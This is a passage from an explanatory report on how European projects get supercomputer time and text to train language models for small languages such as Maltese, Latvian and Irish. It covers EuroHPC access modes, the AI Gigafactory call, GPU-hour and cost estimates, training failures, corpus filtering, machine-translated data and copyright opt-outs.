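The staff at Malta's Antenna can advise on the choice of machine. The company picks LUMI and applies for Playground access with a short form explaining the project. Two working days later it has an account. In the first month it finds that part of its software runs only on NVIDIA chips, and its engineers need two weeks to fix that. They also measure how many tokens one GPU can process in an hour, and use this to calculate that three training attempts, each with a different mixture of Maltese, English and Italian text, will take 30,000 GPU hours.

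That fits within Fast Lane, so the company applies for three months and has an answer in four working days. On four nodes, or 16 GPUs, the work would take 78 days without a break, which leaves little slack in three months. Jobs on a supercomputer also wait in a queue, run for a limited time, and have to save their progress and queue again. The company therefore spreads the work over 16 nodes, where it needs about 20 days of computing and has time left to repeat an attempt that fails.

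At the end of its project, a company writes its report and may keep the model private. It can't keep using free computing hours to answer its customers' questions, because that is ordinary business, so it has to rent or buy machines or pay for the computing time.

A year later the company wants 400,000 GPU hours to train a larger model from scratch. It now needs Large Scale access, for which a panel compares its plan with those of other companies. If it wins an award, it has up to a year to use the hours. If the company had grown past 250 employees by the time it applied, it would no longer count as small or medium-sized and would have to pay or find partners for an EU-funded project.

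The University of Malta could run the same experiment through AI for Science. It would wait until the next cut-off date, and the review would then take about a month. It would also have to share its findings.

### Where the system strains

Computing time used for language models is unavailable to other researchers, such as climate scientists and physicists. One training run of 2 million GPU hours on JUPITER would take about 2% of the EU's yearly share of the machine, as much as forty full Fast Lane awards. If AI projects used both of their quotas in full, 45% of the EU's time would remain for all other work, including weather, materials and particle physics, which filled these machines before 2023. The quotas also protect the other sciences, since the companies' demand could grow much further without a ceiling.

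New machines should ease the competition. The March 2026 overview lists 15 new AI-optimised supercomputers and one major upgrade, which are meant to multiply Europe's public AI computing capacity by five. The 2024 amendment gives AI work priority on them. Simulations such as climate models will benefit less, because many AI chips devote less circuitry to the high-precision arithmetic they need. Companies won't get their own machine soon, because EuroHPC has cancelled its tender for an "industrial-grade" supercomputer intended mainly for industry, a decision it published in November 2026.

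The timing of EuroHPC awards causes more difficulty for language-model projects than the size of the awards. EuroHPC JU set two Extreme Scale cut-offs for 2026, on 4 May and 19 October. Projects accepted in the May round could start on 1 October, and those from the October round can start on 1 April 2027. A team that finished its proposal on 5 May 2026 would wait almost eleven months for computing time. The one-year allocation period then runs whether or not the team is ready. Simulation groups usually have their code and starting data before they apply, but a language-model team may still be negotiating with newspaper publishers or removing duplicates. It also needs time after the main run for instruction tuning and tests. If the text arrives six months late, half of the allocation period has passed. Extending AI for Science awards to a year addresses part of this problem, but a project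 that needs two years must still apply again, with no guarantee of a second award.

Peer review can put language projects at a disadvantage. Reviewers judge a physics proposal by what it would discover, but the most useful thing a Maltese or Irish project can do may be to carefully apply a well-known method to text that nobody has used before, which scores poorly on innovation. Applicants can argue for the project's value under "impact", but the published criteria give no separate credit for serving a neglected language. Open-science requirements can also conflict with publishers' licences, which may allow a university to train on an archive but not to share it.

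These complaints apply much less to the newer industrial modes. A small company can now start within a week, which no national research council offers, and 50,000 GPU hours is enough for a good deal of work on an existing model. Public teams that want to train a large model from scratch have the most difficulty, because they need more hours than the quick modes provide and face the longest reviews. Strategic access solves this for the few projects the board selects, but it also moves the choice from scientific reviewers to the Commission and governments, which have reasons to prefer one big model for all official languages over several small ones.

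### The AI Gigafactory call

In January 2026 the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) amended the 2021 regulation again to allow AI Gigafactories, much larger sites that companies would build and run. EuroHPC opened the competition for them on 30 July. According to *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026), by the digital public goods think tank Open Future, up to seven sites are planned. Four would have at least 75,000 advanced AI chips each, and three would have at least 100,000 each. Even the smallest would have more GPUs than LUMI, Leonardo, MareNostrum 5 and JUPITER combined.

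The headline investment in the EU's AI Gigafactories is €30 billion. Digital Skills and Jobs Platform's *EU AI Gigafactories call open until 12 November* (2026) divides it into up to €10 billion of EU and national money and €20 billion from private investors. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) reports that the EU has committed €1 billion, which participating states must at least match. Another €4 billion depends on the EU's next long-term budget, which governments have yet to agree. If states match both EU sums, public funding would reach the full €10 billion. So far, only €2 billion of public money is firm, about 7% of the headline figure.

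Unlike with JUPITER, the EU and the states will not help pay to build the Gigafactories. They promise in advance to buy computing time once a site is running, and the EU's purchases may not exceed 17% of the cost of the site's computing equipment. The companies raise the capital themselves, can show their banks a guaranteed customer, and have to sell the rest of the time. The tender documents allow large foreign cloud companies to be the main early customers, and the services they offer from a Gigafactory "may not be subject to the overall conditions of sovereignty". Open Future sees a contradiction in this, because the customers most likely to fill the sites are the American companies on which the EU wants to depend less. The public buyers would still own their share of the hours, so a European project could train models there even if the other customers were American.

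Companies have been slow to commit. Von der Leyen had called the private sector's response "overwhelming" in September 2025, but in October 2026 Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that no bids had arrived three weeks before the 12 November deadline, and that the Commission had moved the deadline to 3 December. This is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts usually submit at the last moment. On 5 November, EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) postponed the deadline for one of the competition's two lots to 4 February 2027, so that all member states could finish their budget procedures and commit funds. The other lot kept the December date. Anyone who had already submitted a tender for either lot had to resubmit it.

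In *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), EuroHPC JU expected to choose the winners in early 2027 and to have the sites running within 18 months. Bids for one lot arrive in February, so the choice will probably come later, and the first computing hours are unlikely to be available before the second half of 2028. Projects for under-resourced languages that start before then will have to rely on the existing machines and the new AI Factories. In any case, 100,000 GPUs would add little for a language with as little web text as Irish, because a few hundred can process all of that text in hours.

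## What a training run costs in GPU hours and money

Developers can estimate the computing time for a training run before they apply for it. They need the size of the model, the amount of text and the speed of the machine:

GPU hours = 6 × N × D ÷ (F × u × 3600)

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and F is the GPU's maximum number of arithmetic operations per second, as published by the manufacturer. The fraction of F that the GPU achieves in practice is u, which is always below 1 because the GPU spends part of its time waiting for data from memory and from other GPUs. Dividing by 3,600 converts seconds to hours.

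### Where the 6 comes from

To predict a token, the computer multiplies each parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations per parameter. It then works backwards through the model to find out how to change the parameters. In each layer, it calculates how the loss depends on the layer's parameters and how it depends on the layer's input, and it uses the second result to do the same for the layer before. Each of these two calculations also takes two operations per parameter, so training takes six operations per parameter for each token.

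The formula is an approximation. It leaves out most of the work of attention, the step that compares each token with the others in the passage, and it counts operations for the table that turns tokens into numbers, although the computer only looks those numbers up. For Prelude 9B, OpenEuroLLM's first official model, including attention adds about 7.2 billion operations per token (12 × 36 layers × a width of 4,096 × a passage length of 4,096). Excluding the table, which has 1.07 billion parameters, removes 6.4 billion. The two corrections nearly cancel, changing the total of about 55 billion operations per token by less than 2%.

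### Prelude 9B on Leonardo

According to OpenEuroLLM's model card, Prelude has 9.095 billion parameters and trained on 256 of Leonardo's nodes, or 1,024 GPUs. The run took 1,192,093 steps of 2,048 passages each, with 4,096 tokens per passage, which comes to 10,000,000,876,544 tokens. That is less than one step over 10 trillion, so the developers presumably chose the amount of text first and calculated the number of steps from it.

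Leonardo's GPUs are NVIDIA A100s. The standard A100 has a peak speed of 312 trillion operations per second in the 16-bit arithmetic that Prelude used. With an assumed u of 0.4:

6 × 9.095 billion × 10 trillion ÷ (312 trillion × 0.4 × 3600) ≈ 1.21 million GPU hours

Spread over 1,024 GPUs, that is 49 days without a break. The estimate depends heavily on u:

| Fraction of peak speed (u) | Tokens per second per GPU | GPU hours | Days on 1,024 GPUs |
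|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1,700 | 1.62 million | 66 |
| 0.4 | 2,300 | 1.21 million | 49 |
| 0.5 | 2,900 | 0.97 million | 40 |

Leonardo's custom A100s have about 15% more active cores than the standard version, which lowers the estimate to 1.06 million GPU hours, or 43 days, at a u of 0.4. But the formula does not cover a further stage described in OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B*, in which the developers extended the length of text the model can handle from 4,000 to 256,000 tokens.

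The consortium has also published the run's logs, from which readers can take the average number of tokens that one GPU processed per hour. Dividing the 10 trillion tokens by that number gives the GPU hours without using N, F or u.

Other projects' measurements suggest that 0.4 is a little optimistic. Apertus, a fully open Swiss model with 70 billion parameters, was trained on Alps, the Swiss national supercomputer. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (Coles, Schuppli and colleagues, 2026) reports a speed of about 723 tokens per second per GPU, which is 304 trillion operations per second, or 31% of what the GPU can do. At this speed, Apertus's 15 trillion tokens would take 5.8 million GPU hours, and the real run used over 6 million. A smaller model like Prelude should do somewhat better, because each copy fits on the four GPUs of one node, which exchange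 data much faster than GPUs in different nodes.

Developers can also use the formula in reverse to estimate how much text an award will cover. A Fast Lane award of 50,000 GPU hours on Leonardo would be enough to train a model of Prelude's size on about 410 billion tokens, over thirty times the Latvian text in the largest public web collection. A team adapting an existing model to Latvian therefore needs only one of the quick access modes. Training from scratch takes millions of hours mostly because of the text in larger languages. English, code and mathematics made up about 80% of Prelude's training text.

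According to OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude*, the consortium's next model will have 32 billion parameters. If it also trains on 10 trillion tokens, it will need about 4.3 million GPU hours on Leonardo, or 1,024 GPUs running for almost six months.

### Models that use only some of their parameters

Many recent models are mixtures of experts. Part of each layer consists of blocks called experts, and a small component picks a few of them for each token. The formula counts only the active parameters, those used to process a given token.

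EUROPA, the consortium that won the Commission's competition for an open frontier model, is preparing a model of this kind on JUPITER. *Training a 1T-Parameter MoE on EU public infrastructure with PyTorch and TorchTitan* (Simpson, 2026) describes a test version with 951.9 billion parameters, 32.8 billion of them active for each token. Training first ran at 90 tokens per second per GPU and reached about 1,300 after tuning.

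By the formula, this tuning raised u from less than 0.02 to about 0.26. Training on 10 trillion tokens would have taken 31 million GPU hours at the original speed, close to 30% of the EU's yearly share of JUPITER, and would take about 2.1 million at the new speed. The tuning was worth more to the project than most awards of computing time would be, and only experienced engineers can do it.

Even well-tuned mixture-of-experts runs tend to use less of a GPU's peak speed than ordinary runs, because the GPUs must constantly send tokens to the processors that hold the right experts. Wojdyla (2026), in *Expert parallelism at hero scale*, reports 21.5% of peak speed for a model with 535 billion parameters, 23 billion of them active, on newer commercial hardware.

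### The price of a GPU hour

A rental price for one type of GPU has to be converted before it applies to another, because GPUs differ in speed. NVIDIA's B200, which cloud companies rent out, has a peak speed of about 2,250 trillion operations per second, seven times that of an A100.

Vergnes, an independent developer, reported training a small model for 43 hours on eight rented B200s for $998, or $2.90 per GPU hour (*Training a 3.8B LLM to 0.384 CORE for $998*, September 2026). The table assumes that the monetary value of a GPU hour is proportional to the chip's peak speed, and that u is 0.4 on every machine.

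| GPU | Machine | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | GPU hours for Prelude | Value of one hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Leonardo | 312 | 1.21 million | $0.40 |
| MI250X | LUMI | 383 | 0.99 million | $0.49 |
| H100 or GH200 | MareNostrum 5, JUPITER | 990 | 0.38 million | $1.28 |
| B200 | Rented | 2,250 | 0.17 million | $2.90 |

On these assumptions, Prelude's main run was worth about $490,000. Multiplying its 1.21 million A100 hours by the B200 price would give $3.5 million, which overstates the value about sevenfold.

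The range around $490,000 is wide. Vergnes's small run needed about one 360th of Prelude's arithmetic, so at the same efficiency Prelude would cost $360,000. But that run used a single machine, so it wasn't slowed by a network between nodes. If a large run on B200s achieved only 20% of peak speed, the cost would be nearly $1 million. One person's bill for eight GPUs is also only a rough guide to the price of a thousand linked by a fast network. Anyone who rented A100s would probably pay more than $0.40 an hour, because older chips tend to be worse value. Vergnes found that even H100s, which are newer than A100s, did less work per dollar than B200s.

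OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced in December a strategic allocation of over 10 million free GPU hours across four machines. At these values, it would be worth about $4 million if all of it were on Leonardo and $13 million if all of it were on JUPITER. A Fast Lane award of 50,000 hours is worth $20,000 on Leonardo and $64,000 on JUPITER, so JUPITER is the better choice for a small company that needs the most computing, if its software runs there.

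The cost to taxpayers is lower than the rental value. Dividing JUPITER's €500 million cost by the 1.26 billion GPU hours it could supply in six years gives about €0.40 an hour, or €0.50 if the GPUs are busy 80% of the time. The comparable rental value is $1.28 an hour, which also has to cover a cloud company's profit, idle machines and customer service.

BigScience measured 433 megawatt hours of electricity use for BLOOM's main training run, which took about 1.08 million GPU hours. The Apertus team estimated that training its 70-billion-parameter model used about 5 gigawatt hours.

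### The rest of the bill

The final run uses only part of the GPU hours and money spent on a model. OpenEuroLLM (2025) received 1.5 million GPU hours on LUMI in May 2025 to test ways of filtering text and mixing languages on small models before it began any large one. Judged by peak speed, that award provided about one and a half times the compute of Prelude's main run.

Trial models use up such awards quickly. The consortium's 38 single-language models took about 114,000 GPU hours in total. OpenEuroLLM also trained 2-billion-parameter models on as many as 4 trillion tokens. By the formula, each run of that length would need about 107,000 GPU hours on Leonardo. These trials save money if they prevent a mistake in a run ten times as long.

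Generating synthetic training text can take more computing time than training on it. OpenEuroLLM's *MultiSynt* describes a project with 3 million GPU hours on Leonardo to generate such text in European languages, about two and a half times the estimate for Prelude's main run. EuroLLM and later models will also use the text, so only part of those hours should count toward Prelude.

By contrast, turning finished text into tokens uses little computing time but puts a heavy load on storage. The Apertus team needed about 60 node hours to tokenise its whole collection, but its test runs and the tokenisation itself strained the shared disks so much that other users of Alps had trouble reaching their files.

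After the main run, the Apertus team asked volunteers to label a sample of its instruction examples, tried several models as automatic filters, and used the best one to check the full set. It then trained Apertus by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a scoring system rates them, and training makes the better ones more likely. This required running many copies of the model at once, with software that developers had rarely used on thousands of GPUs. Building one version of the software package could take 8 to 10 hours, so engineers might test only one or two corrections a day.

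Salaries probably cost the most. Twenty people at €100,000 a year each (both figures are invented) would cost €2 million a year, about four times the rental value of Prelude's main run. The ELLIS Institute Tübingen, an OpenEuroLLM partner, gives the project's total budget as €37.4 million. The rental value of Prelude's main run was perhaps 1% to 3% of that, and the consortium got the computing time free, in addition to the budget.

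### Queues, time limits and allocation periods

Jobs on a scientific supercomputer wait in a queue and run for a limited time, often 24 hours, whereas a company that rents a cluster can leave one job running for weeks. On Leonardo, a scheduling program called Slurm holds each job until enough nodes are free, according to a guide by GLADIA, a research group in Rome.

Under a 24-hour limit, a 49-day run takes at least 49 consecutive jobs. If each one waits three hours for its 256 nodes, the waiting adds six days. The Apertus team avoided most of this delay by arranging special priority with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which runs Alps. Each job saved its progress shortly before its time ran out, and the next one continued from there. The centre's engineers also moved nodes from other uses to Apertus when the deadline approached, and kept a minimum number running for it when other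 urgent work took most of the machine. A visiting team on a EuroHPC machine cannot count on that much help.

Short allocation periods leave little room for delay. EuroHPC JU's *Towards European Digital Sovereignty* lists 300,000 node hours (1.2 million GPU hours) on Leonardo for a model centred on Italian, to be used within two months from October 2025. To use the whole award, the team would have to run 205 nodes day and night, or 266 if it lost the first two weeks to software problems. Another project received 600,000 node hours for three months, according to EuroHPC JU's *Federated Core Training of Large Language Models*, and would need to run 272 nodes continuously to use them all.

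### Checkpoints and failures

A run on a thousand GPUs usually stops when one of them fails, because each step needs results from all of them. Developers therefore save a checkpoint, a full copy of the state of the training, at regular intervals and restart from the latest one. A common rule, the Young–Daly formula, gives the best interval:

interval = √(2 × time lost in saving a checkpoint × average time between failures)

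If each save pauses training for one minute and something fails every twelve hours, the best interval between saves is 38 minutes. The Apertus team used this rule and saved every 250 steps, or about every 24 minutes at full speed on 4,096 GPUs. OpenEuroLLM saved Prelude every 2,400 steps, or about every 2.4 hours if u was 0.4. If each save again pauses training for a minute, the rule gives that interval for a run that fails about once a week. Each failure would waste 1.2 hours on average, or about 1,200 GPU hours, and thirty failures would add only 3% to the run.

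Finding the cause of a failure takes longer than recovering from it. Many faults do not appear in small tests. During Apertus's reinforcement learning, two programs on the same node sometimes picked the same network address at random and crashed. The chance of this was about 0.6% on one node, but the chance of it happening on at least one of 256 nodes was 1 − 0.994²⁵⁶, or 79%, so most large jobs failed.

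Other faults were in low-level system software. Nodes on Alps kept crashing because of a Linux bug. Programmers had fixed it in 2022, but the newest version the centre had tested for Alps still contained it, so the centre's engineers worked around it by altering NVIDIA's driver. They also found that communication between GPUs was slow because urgent network messages were sent at ordinary priority and delayed by other traffic.

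Sharing the machine caused some problems. Early Apertus runs slowed down unpredictably when other users' jobs were reading and writing on the same disks. The speed became steady after the team moved its training text to faster solid-state storage and its checkpoints to ordinary hard disks. Internet providers also mistook the team's traffic for an attack when it contacted large numbers of websites to check whether their owners allowed the use of their text. If the providers had blocked the centre's addresses, scientists in other fields would have lost access to outside services. A storm interrupted the machine's lake-water cooling. The main run took about three months, but the core of the project lasted eight.

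### AMD software and moving between machines

Moving to LUMI can take weeks because engineers write most AI software for CUDA, NVIDIA's programming system, while LUMI's AMD GPUs use ROCm. PyTorch, the toolkit that most developers use, works with both, so much of a training program will run on LUMI unchanged. But a team would have to rewrite any parts that engineers wrote by hand in CUDA to gain speed. For example, the Swiss centre's engineers wrote a CUDA version of one of Apertus's mathematical functions, which made it run about 20% faster. Argonne National Laboratory (2026), which trains models on an American supercomputer with Intel GPUs, teaches developers to keep CUDA out of their own code so that it can run on any machine, though it may run more slowly.

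OpenEuroLLM has to move between supercomputers because its strategic allocation is divided among LUMI, Leonardo, JUPITER and MareNostrum 5. Its software therefore has to run on both AMD and NVIDIA chips.

A team moving to another supercomputer must first copy its data. OpenEuroLLM's *Initial Training Data Catalogue* reports that the consortium's collection on LUMI takes up about 110 terabytes compressed, with copies planned for MareNostrum 5 and Leonardo. One copy takes about a day at a steady 10 gigabits per second, or about ten days at 1 gigabit per second. The team must then check that the copies are identical, rebuild its software for the new machine and test how fast it runs there. It may also have to apply for storage, since 110 terabytes is far more than centres usually give a new project.

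## Finding enough text in small languages

Text is harder to obtain than computing time. A Maltese project can apply for more GPU hours, but it has to work with the Maltese that people have already written. *MultiSynt/MT* (Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues, 2026) counts 609 billion tokens of German, 17.2 billion of Latvian and 1.0 billion of Maltese in HPLT 3.0, the open web collection from the European HPLT consortium. German had 31 times as much text as Latvian in the older collections and now has 35 times as much, so bigger crawls have not narrowed the gap.

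### From web crawl to corpus

A crawler finds pages by following links, so it reaches well-linked sites sooner and more often than sites with few links, such as a Maltese parish newsletter. It also misses private messages, most broadcast speech and newspapers behind a paywall. The text it does collect can come mostly from one kind of site. Oepen and colleagues found that in the HPLT 3.0 dataset, Bible sites supply more than half of the documents in up to 25 languages, many of them African.

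Software then guesses each page's language from its letter patterns, and its mistakes do the most damage in small languages. In a made-up example, a crawl contains a million pages of Spanish and 1,000 of Asturian, a related language of northern Spain. If the software labels one Spanish page in a thousand as Asturian, the Asturian collection receives 1,000 Spanish pages, so half of it is Spanish. Native or fluent speakers checked random samples of HPLT 3.0 in 23 languages. They judged 19–31% of the Asturian documents to be in the wrong language, compared with at most 2% of the Catalan documents and 66–75% of the Bosnian ones, where most of the mislabeled text was Serbian, which is very similar.

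The next step removes repeated pages. HPLT's software reduces each document to a short list of numbers, calculated so that similar documents share many of them, and keeps one document from each group of near-copies. For HPLT 2.0 the consortium did this separately for each crawl or source. For HPLT 3.0 it compared all the crawls together, except in English, Russian and Chinese, where that would have taken too much computing. The average share of unique passages rose from 52% to 73%. Small and medium languages generally gained most, since repetition had made many of them look better supplied than they were. In HPLT 2.0, Wikipedia supplied at least a quarter of the documents in more than 20 languages, probably because successive crawls had picked up the same articles. In HPLT 3.0 it does so in only seven.

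Finally, software scores each document on signs such as its length, stray symbols and mixture of languages, and drops those with the lowest scores. Faroese has fewer than 100,000 speakers, and cleaning reduced its collection from 773,000 documents to 240,000, and from 166 million words to 93 million, according to the catalogue entry *HPLT – Faroese*. Wikipedia accounts for 10% of the remaining documents, and five news sites, including the public broadcaster's, for another 11%. Occitan has similarly little text. *An Expanded Massive Multilingual Dataset for High-Performance Language Technologies (HPLT)* (2025), the paper on HPLT 2.0, lists 103 million tokens (roughly words) of Occitan, compared with 71 billion of Dutch.

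### How EuroLLM-22B filtered its text

The *EuroLLM-22B* team used different sources depending on how much text a language had. For English it took pages that an existing classifier had rated above 2 for educational value, on a scale from 0 to 5. For German, Spanish, French and Italian it used RedPajama-Data-v2, whose makers had already removed duplicates. For the other languages, including Latvian, Irish and Maltese, it combined four web collections (HPLT, MADLAD-400, CulturaX and mC4). These overlap, so the team removed duplicates and checked the language of each page again. It then applied simple rules to all the non-English text:

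| Unit | Removed if |
|---|---|
| Page | It has fewer than 200 characters |
| Page | It contains "lorem ipsum", "javascript" or a curly bracket |
| Paragraph | More than 40% of its characters are capitals |
| Paragraph | It has more than one symbol for every ten words |
| Paragraph | More than a fifth of its words contain no letters |

The team also used a small statistical language model to measure each page's perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss defined earlier. A list of search keywords gets a higher perplexity than ordinary sentences because it is harder to predict. In the method that the team adapted, the small model is trained on Wikipedia. Dialect, slang and dialogue also differ from encyclopedia text, so the filter can mistake them for junk.

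The last filter, EuroFilter, gives each page a score from 0 to 5. To build it, the developers machine-translated English pages that the English classifier had scored for educational value, then trained a multilingual model to predict those scores. They used EuroFilter's scores to divide the web text into three quality tiers, one for each phase of training, with the best text last. The first phase covers about 90% of the tokens. For the earlier 9-billion-parameter model, the team had used the scores only to choose text for the last two phases.

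EuroFilter may misjudge text in other languages for several reasons. Its quality standard comes from English pages that suit an English-speaking classroom, so a Latvian folk tale or a report on a village council may score badly even if it is well written and rare. It was also trained on translated text, which differs from native text in idiom and word order. Its training examples covered only the languages that the Tower v2 translation system supported. Idahl and colleagues used a later model of the same family for 16 languages, which did not include Latvian, Irish or Maltese. EuroFilter probably scores text in those three using patterns learned from the languages in its training data.

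Native speakers can disagree about the quality of a text. When two Czech speakers checked HPLT samples for unnatural text, one marked 34% of the documents and the other 1%.

The evidence for strict filtering is weaker than its popularity suggests. Oepen and colleagues trained three Spanish models on 100 billion tokens each, using HPLT's quality scores to choose the text. The model trained on the lowest-scoring text was clearly worse, but the one trained on the highest-scoring text did not clearly beat the one trained on a random sample, perhaps because its text was less varied. Results for French were similar. For small languages, none of which has enough text for such a test, a mild filter that removes only the worst pages seems safer. The Swiss developers of Apertus went further. According to *Apertus* (2025), the report on its first version, they applied quality filters only to the 20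 languages with the most text and used the rest of their multilingual collection as it was.

### Institutions, libraries and publishers

A parallel text is a document together with its translation, matched sentence by sentence or page by page. EU institutions produce many parallel texts because they publish laws and many other documents in all the official languages. EuroLLM's sources include European Parliament debates, EU legislation, and documents from the European Central Bank, the European Medicines Agency and the European Court of Auditors. EuroLLM's developers kept only sentence pairs with English on one side, and discarded any that scored too low in two programs that estimate translation quality.

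For Maltese and Irish, EU documents are a rare source of careful professional writing, though a model that learns mainly from them may write in the style of a regulation. Almost none of these documents are in Catalan because it is not an official EU language. Researchers can also look for translations on the web. Oepen and colleagues found 1.1 billion matching sentence pairs between English and 28 European languages. Danish had over 120 million, and Nynorsk, the less common of the two written standards of Norwegian, had about 350,000.

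National libraries hold text that web crawlers cannot reach. Norwegian law requires publishers to deposit copies of their work, which has helped the National Library of Norway digitise almost all books in Norwegian and about 85% of the newspapers ever published in the country. In 2023, rightsholders asked the government for compensation if developers used their work, and the culture ministry asked the library for evidence. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (de la Rosa, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2024) reports the resulting experiment.

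The researchers started with a collection of 40 billion words from the web and other open sources. They then added copyrighted books and newspapers, along with more foreign text to keep the languages in proportion, which brought the total to 82 billion. Where scans were poor or articles were behind a paywall, the broadcasters NRK and TV2 and two newspaper groups supplied the text. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on each collection, using the same number of tokens, and tested both on 28 Norwegian tasks. They then trained the model from the smaller collection further on nine different selections of the copyrighted material. Training the project's 17 models took 270,000 GPU hours, partly on LUMI.

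Books and newspapers together tended to improve the models, while fiction seemed to make them worse. The test tasks mostly covered facts, comprehension, grammar and translation, so better storytelling would have done little to raise the scores. The researchers did not release the models trained on protected text.

A later agreement allows such a release. According to the National Library of Norway, the government and Kopinor, which licenses copying for rightsholders, agreed in December 2025 that developers could use press material published up to one year before a model's release. Kopinor says the agreement covers Norwegian and Sami models, pays the rightsholders, and is the first of its kind internationally. Kopinor's *Agreement on the use of copyright-protected material* (2026) lists a much wider group of rightsholders, including associations of authors, book publishers, photographers and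 journalists.

The agreement also limits how people can use the models. The licence from the National Library of Norway (2026) forbids using a model mainly to summarise or replace the newspapers it was trained on, unless the user has a separate agreement with the copyright holders. A start-up could use the model to draft letters but not to run a news digest. Such a model does not meet the usual definition of open source, which allows no restrictions on what a model is used for. It is also not fully open if the newspapers remain unpublished. Since the agreement covers only Norwegian and Sami models, a Europe-wide project would probably have to negotiate its own.

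### Machine translation

Researchers from OpenEuroLLM, EuroLLM and HPLT partners built MultiSynt/MT by translating English web pages into 36 languages. Idahl and colleagues started with a random sample of 155 million pages, about 100 billion tokens, from the top quality tier of NVIDIA's Nemotron-CC web collection.

The researchers used two kinds of translation software. Tower+ consists of language models specialised in translation. They used its 9-billion-parameter version for 16 languages and its 72-billion-parameter version for German, Finnish, Italian, Spanish and Swedish. OPUS-MT and HPLT-MT are families of much smaller translation models, with roughly 75 to 230 million parameters each. These families covered all 36 languages and were the only option for Latvian, Irish and Maltese. These models translate short passages, so the software split long sentences, merged short ones, and then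 reassembled the pages. Because each passage is translated separately, the model may lack the context needed to identify what a pronoun such as "she" refers to.

Before choosing the translation systems, the researchers asked one native speaker of each of seven languages to rate ten pages translated by each of six systems, without telling them which system had translated which page. Tower+ was rated highest in every language. OPUS-MT did about as well on average as general-purpose models such as EuroLLM-9B. The study did not include Latvian, Irish or Maltese.

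The finished collection contains 4.8 trillion tokens, or 7.1 trillion counting every system's version of the same page. The table compares it with the web text in HPLT 3.0. The last column gives the proportion of text that would be translated if a developer used all of both collections.

| Language | Web text (billion tokens) | Translated text (billion tokens) | Translated share |
|---|---|---|---|
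| German | 609.3 | 112.1 | 16% |
| Latvian | 17.2 | 154.2 | 90% |
| Maltese | 1.0 | 178.4 | 99% |

Maltese has more translated tokens than German mainly because the tokeniser breaks Maltese words into more pieces. The source pages are largely the same for every language, so training a model on all 36 versions would repeat much the same content 36 times.

To test the translations, the researchers trained models with 2.15 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either translated text from MultiSynt/MT or native text from HPLT 2.0. In Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on OPUS-MT translations needed only 28 billion tokens to match the average score that the models trained on native text reached after 100 billion. After 100 billion tokens, they scored about 15% higher. In Swedish, the only language with models for all three translation systems, the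 choice of system made almost no difference to the scores.

This does not show that translated text is better than native text. The English pages had passed a much stricter quality filter than the pages in HPLT 2.0, which Idahl and colleagues acknowledge could explain the whole gain. Many of the tests are translations from English, and their questions tended to resemble the translated pages more than the native ones. The researchers also trained each model only once. Even Danish, the smallest of the five languages, has 63 billion tokens of web text, so the experiment provides little evidence about Maltese.

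The evidence on fluency is mixed. The researchers had models trained on translated text complete 100 sentences in each of five languages, and another model, DeepSeek V3.1, compared the results with those of models trained on native text. It ranked the models in the same order as the systems that translated their training text, with Tower+ ahead of OPUS-MT, and rated all of them at least as highly as the native-text models. People who compared texts without knowing their origin preferred the native-text models more often in five of six languages, but they made only 482 judgements in total, including just 20 for Spanish.

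Norwegian gave the clearest evidence for training on native rather than translated text. In both written standards, models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing idioms and answering questions from the public broadcaster's quizzes. Translated pages keep the subjects of their English originals, so they rarely mention Norwegian politicians or television programmes. The models trained on native text also had the better average over all 33 Norwegian task configurations, though those trained on translated text did better late in training on two tests that Norwegians had adapted from English.

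Translated text also tends to have a smaller vocabulary, English sentence patterns and fewer idioms. Errors may be a greater danger in the smallest languages, where the translation models had less text to learn from and a model trained on everything in the table would process 178 translated words or word pieces for each native one. Because the collection is public, future crawls may also include it and pass its mistakes on to later translation systems. The researchers labelled it as synthetic and recommend mixing it with native text.

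### Copyright, opt-outs and disclosure

The EU's 2019 copyright directive contains two exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text. Article 3 lets research organisations, libraries and other heritage institutions copy works for scientific research if they have lawful access to them, and rightsholders cannot opt out. Article 4 lets anyone mine lawfully accessible works for any purpose, unless the rightsholder has reserved the right to do so. For online text, that reservation should be machine-readable. The EU's 2024 AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting Article 4 reservations.

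The research exception lets a university study a newspaper archive without asking each publisher, but it is less clear whether the exception still applies once the university gives the resulting model to companies, as most sovereign-model projects want to do. Compilers of open collections leave some of the legal checks to their users. The HPLT consortium, for example, claims no rights over the text in its collection, tells users to check that their use is lawful where they live, and accepts requests to remove material.

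Site owners usually opt out through robots.txt, a file that lists the pages crawlers should not visit. Common Crawl follows the version in place on the day of the crawl, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 may still have ten years of articles in older crawls. The Apertus team applied opt-outs retroactively. It downloaded the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English websites and the million websites in other languages that contributed the most text. If a file blocked AI crawlers, the team deleted the blocked pages from all the crawls since 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the others.

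The method protects large sites better than small ones, because the text of a local newspaper outside the top million stays in the collection even if its robots.txt file prohibits crawling. The team also treated a site as available if it could not retrieve the file. For its Internet Archive pages, HPLT combines all versions of a site's robots.txt from the years of a crawl and obeys every prohibition in any of them. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) report in *Apertus 1.5* that the new version of the Swiss model keeps the retroactive opt-outs.

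The AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models, including open ones, to publish a summary of their training data using a European Commission template. They must list the main data collections and the most heavily used websites, but need not publish the text itself. Apertus came with documentation in this format, and Xu and colleagues also published a list of the training datasets with their versions and licences. A Latvian publisher can learn more from such a list than from a short summary, because it can download the datasets and search them for its own articles.

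### What the legal limits cost

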